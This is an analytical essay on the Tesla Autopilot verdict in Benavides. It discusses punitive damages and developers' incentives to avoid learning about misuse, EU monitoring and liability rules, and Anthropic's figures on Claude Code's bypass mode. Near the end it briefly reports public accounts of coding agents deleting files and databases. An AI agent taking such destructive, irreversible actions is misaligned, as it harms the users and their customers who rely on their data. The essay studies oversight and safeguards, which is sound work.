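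The plaintiffs had two kinds of evidence, which prove different things. The first concerned what Tesla knew. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the NTSB recommended that six carmakers, including Tesla, limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to sense whether drivers were engaged. Tesla did not respond. It also had a record of McGee's strikeouts and a survey it had commissioned in Germany, in which 47 of 675 drivers, about 7%, thought that the car could drive itself.

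The other evidence concerned marketing. Tesla had stated in a commercial that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". Elon Musk had predicted in 2017 that owners would be able to sleep in their cars within about two years. Two days before the crash, he suggested that human intervention would soon make driving less safe.

Marketing can shape what buyers expect, so it is relevant to whether a danger was obvious, but it is weak evidence of why McGee looked down. There was no evidence that he had seen the commercial or heard Musk's statements. He did not think Musk had influenced his purchase, although he had probably watched videos of people driving Teslas hands-free. Bloom dismissed the negligent misrepresentation claim because nothing showed that the victims themselves had relied on anything Tesla said. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, the court also called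 the plaintiffs "misleading" and "manipulative" for taking statements out of context.

A developer may ignore a log full of strikeouts even if its advertising is scrupulous, or oversell its product without having any data. Bloom relied on both problems when she allowed punitive damages, citing the NTSB's recommendation, evidence that Tesla could restrict Autopilot to suitable roads but had not, and public statements that arguably misrepresented the risks.

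In February 2025, a Florida appeals court had reached the opposite result in *Tesla v. Banner*, refusing to allow punitive damages over another Autopilot crash because the record did not show that Tesla knew its features were likely to cause death or serious injury. Bloom thought her case was different because the plaintiffs had produced evidence that Tesla knew of the danger, and because other manufacturers had shown that they could avoid it.

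### The award and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) called the result a major vindication of the plaintiffs' theory but noted that it might not survive an appeal. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, a jury had cleared Tesla after hearing that the driver had been drinking. *Benavides* was the first such case with a third-party victim, according to Marquette Law School. A jury may find it easier to blame only the driver when the driver or the driver's family is suing.

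The jury put the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's 33% share came to $42.57 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, which brought Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla had rejected an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

More than four-fifths of the award therefore depends on Tesla's state of mind. The plaintiffs could win compensation for a defective design without proving that Tesla knew anything, but not punitive damages.

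In a ruling made public on 20 February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla's appeal is pending before the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of those three states filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

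The appeals court could cancel the judgment, order a new trial, or change only the punitive damages. Florida normally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages, and the sides disagree about whether to calculate the cap from the full $129 million in compensatory damages or only Tesla's share. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits punitive damages to no more than the amount of its share.

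| Punitive damages | Amount | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|
| As the jury awarded | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Three times Tesla's share | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Equal to Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| None | $0 | $42.6 million |

If the cap applies to the full $129 million, it allows up to $387 million and the award stands.

### Tesla's side

In its motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash because he was speeding in the dark with his foot on the accelerator and his eyes on the floor. According to the company, no car in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator, and tests showed that even that year's most advanced cars could not have avoided a crash at his speed. Tesla also argued that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". Any safety feature, including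 a seat belt, may embolden a few people while protecting many more.

The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), joined by several other business groups, adds that the missing technologies were not standard in 2019 and had drawbacks. A car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake unnecessarily, and the car behind may hit it. The groups fear that companies will add fewer safety features if adding one exposes them to liability for leaving out others.

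This is a strong answer to the claim that the car should have braked. Under Florida law, juries must judge a product by the technology of its time, and Tesla may well be right about what other cars could do.

This answer is weaker on monitoring and on where Autopilot would run. The plaintiffs pointed out that Cadillac's Super Cruise already would not operate outside the roads it was designed for. A lockout that continues after the driver shifts into Park required no new technology. Tesla can correctly reply that neither change would have stopped McGee from driving manually and dropping his phone. The jury did not need certainty, though, to find that the design was a substantial cause. A driver who does not think the car is keeping him safe may be less willing to search the floor at 62 mph.

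The 67% is consistent with most of what Tesla said about McGee. The jury could accept that he was reckless and still think a company with 23 warnings about him should have acted.

### Does knowing make things worse for the developer?

A cautious lawyer might advise a company not to collect data about misuse if that data can raise a judgment from $43 million to $243 million. An Axon manager similarly justified not keeping the original drafts of police reports as a way to spare customers "disclosure headaches".

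Suppose, with invented numbers, that misuse of a product will cause $100 million of harm, and that juries assign half the fault to users, so the developer pays $50 million. The developer can study the problem at almost no cost, and if it does, it will find a fix that costs $40 million and prevents 60% of the harm. If it then does nothing, juries will add $40 million in punitive damages.

| What the developer does | Total harm | What the developer pays |
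|---|---|---|
| Doesn't look | $100 million | $50 million |
| Looks and fixes the problem | $40 million | $60 million ($20 million in damages, $40 million for the fix) |
| Looks and does nothing | $100 million | $90 million |

The fix is worth making because it costs $40 million and prevents $60 million of harm, but the developer saves $10 million by never looking for the problem. Punitive damages work once the developer has looked, because they make fixing the problem cheaper than doing nothing, but they also increase the developer's incentive not to look.

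The example exaggerates by assuming that the developer already knows roughly what it would find. A company that hasn't looked can't tell whether the fix will cost $40 million or $40,000, and a cheap fix would save it money. It might also lose customers if the danger became public some other way.

Ignorance gives a developer only limited legal protection. A court can hold a developer liable for a defective design regardless of what it knew, and the duty to warn covers dangers it should have known about. Ignorance mainly protects a developer from punishment, but not very reliably, because a jury may see it as reckless if it deliberately avoided learning about an obvious danger.

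In its brief for Tesla, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for free enterprise, argues instead that courts should not allow punitive damages against a manufacturer that took steps to reduce the risk, even if people disagree about whether it did enough. Tesla says its engineers considered how drivers might misuse Autopilot, studied how it affected their behaviour and kept reviewing data from the road. In 2016 it introduced the three-strikes rule that locked drivers out of Autopilot.

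It makes sense to count such work in a developer's favour, since otherwise a company that studies misuse looks worse than one that doesn't, but the work shouldn't be a complete defence. The three-strikes rule was a real improvement, but McGee's log showed that he could undo it by shifting into Park. A developer that knows its remedy has failed for a particular user and does nothing about it should not get full credit for that remedy.

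A better rule would protect a company's efforts to look for misuse, but not its failure to act on what it finds. American evidence law already gives repairs similar protection. Plaintiffs generally can't use a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective, because companies might otherwise hesitate to improve their products. No equally general rule protects a company's own study of misuse.

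Hiding data after a crash deserves no such protection. Tesla told the plaintiffs that some of the crash data did not exist, but an outside researcher recovered it. Electrek reports that in October 2025 Judge Bloom sanctioned the company for conduct she called "willful" and "deliberate". Two months earlier, Tesla had cited a ruling that found no bad faith in its handling of the data. If companies could lose inconvenient records without penalty, they could use the data they collect and still avoid the consequences of having it.

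### Duties to monitor

Lawmakers can also counter the temptation not to look by requiring developers to monitor their systems. Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. Providers must use what they learn to update their risk assessment, which covers foreseeable misuse, and must report serious incidents to the authorities.

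This duty, like the Act's oversight rules, will have little effect before December 2027 and even then will not cover most cars or ordinary coding agents. UN Regulation 171 separately requires carmakers to monitor how their driver-assistance systems perform on the road and report safety-critical events.

Such duties only partly solve the problem, because the developer still chooses much of what it measures. Ford collected gaze data from the two BlueCruise crashes, and its software rated both drivers attentive. A company could analyse millions of ratings like those and conclude in good faith that its drivers were watching the road. To find the drivers who fool the sensor, it needs an independent check, such as a sample of images that people review. If a monitoring rule doesn't require a check of this kind, the company may collect a lot of data and still learn little about whether its drivers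 are paying attention.

Requiring companies to report incidents without requiring them to record them can even make matters worse, because a company that records less has less to report. American carmakers are under this kind of rule for crashes.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive instead governs who must pay compensation when a defective product causes harm. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and three of its rules matter here.

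A manufacturer remains responsible for software it controls after the sale, including for failing to supply updates needed to keep the product safe. A carmaker that could tighten its monitoring remotely can't simply answer that the car was safe when it left the factory.

The directive's preamble also counts some misuse as foreseeable use and gives the example of a machine operator whose concentration lapses. That example fits McGee well, but it fits a driver with a plastic head on the dashboard much less, because the preamble covers only misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances".

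Under the EU's new directive, as under the previous one, a manufacturer can't reduce what it owes a victim because a third party was also at fault, although it may try to recover some of the money from that person. A carmaker with a defective product would therefore owe an injured pedestrian all of their losses, whereas Tesla owes 33% of the victims' losses in the Florida case.

Under that last rule, the developer in the invented example is liable for all the harm, so it would pay $100 million if it didn't look but only $80 million if it looked and made the fix. This removes the incentive to stay ignorant, even without punitive damages. But it does so only where courts would find the product defective, and a manufacturer might persuade them that a car was safe enough until someone deliberately fooled it.

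Courts in EU countries will also be able to order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and to presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. This discourages companies from hiding data but does nothing to make them collect it, since they can't disclose records they don't have.

### A developer that publishes its own figures

According to Anthropic's statistics, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in bypass mode. These figures make a useful test because the company has some knowledge at every level.

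The warnings Anthropic attached to bypass mode show that misuse was foreseeable from the start. Later reports included public accounts of agents deleting files and databases, though not all of these involved bypass mode.

The aggregate data show that the setting is common, but not how often it leads to harm. They give the company a reason to find out. It could have the software check for a container when a session starts, then compare the damage in sessions with and without one.

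Anthropic acted on part of what it knew by making automated review the default, but not for the users the data described, who had already set bypass mode as their default. A reminder whenever bypass mode starts outside a container would be easy to add, although many users would learn to ignore it. A stricter option would be to block the mode there unless the user or an administrator had specifically allowed it.

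In a live session, the software can detect its mode with certainty, whereas a car can't detect its driver's state as reliably. The software may not be able to detect whether the database it can reach is real. A developer could reasonably leave most of these sessions alone and intervene only when the agent is about to do something irreversible, such as deleting a storage volume. Claude Code's automated review already makes that kind of judgment for users who have it enabled.

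American law probably requires little of Anthropic here. A user who selects a mode with "dangerously" in its name can't easily claim to be unaware of the risk, and much of the damage is financial. The user's customers have the best complaint because they never saw the warning.

Anthropic should not be faulted for publishing. It would have had the same records, and the same reasons to act on them, if it had kept them private. Publishing let other people check its reasoning, notice what the numbers don't cover and ask for more. A rival that collects the same data and publishes nothing has the same obligations to its users.
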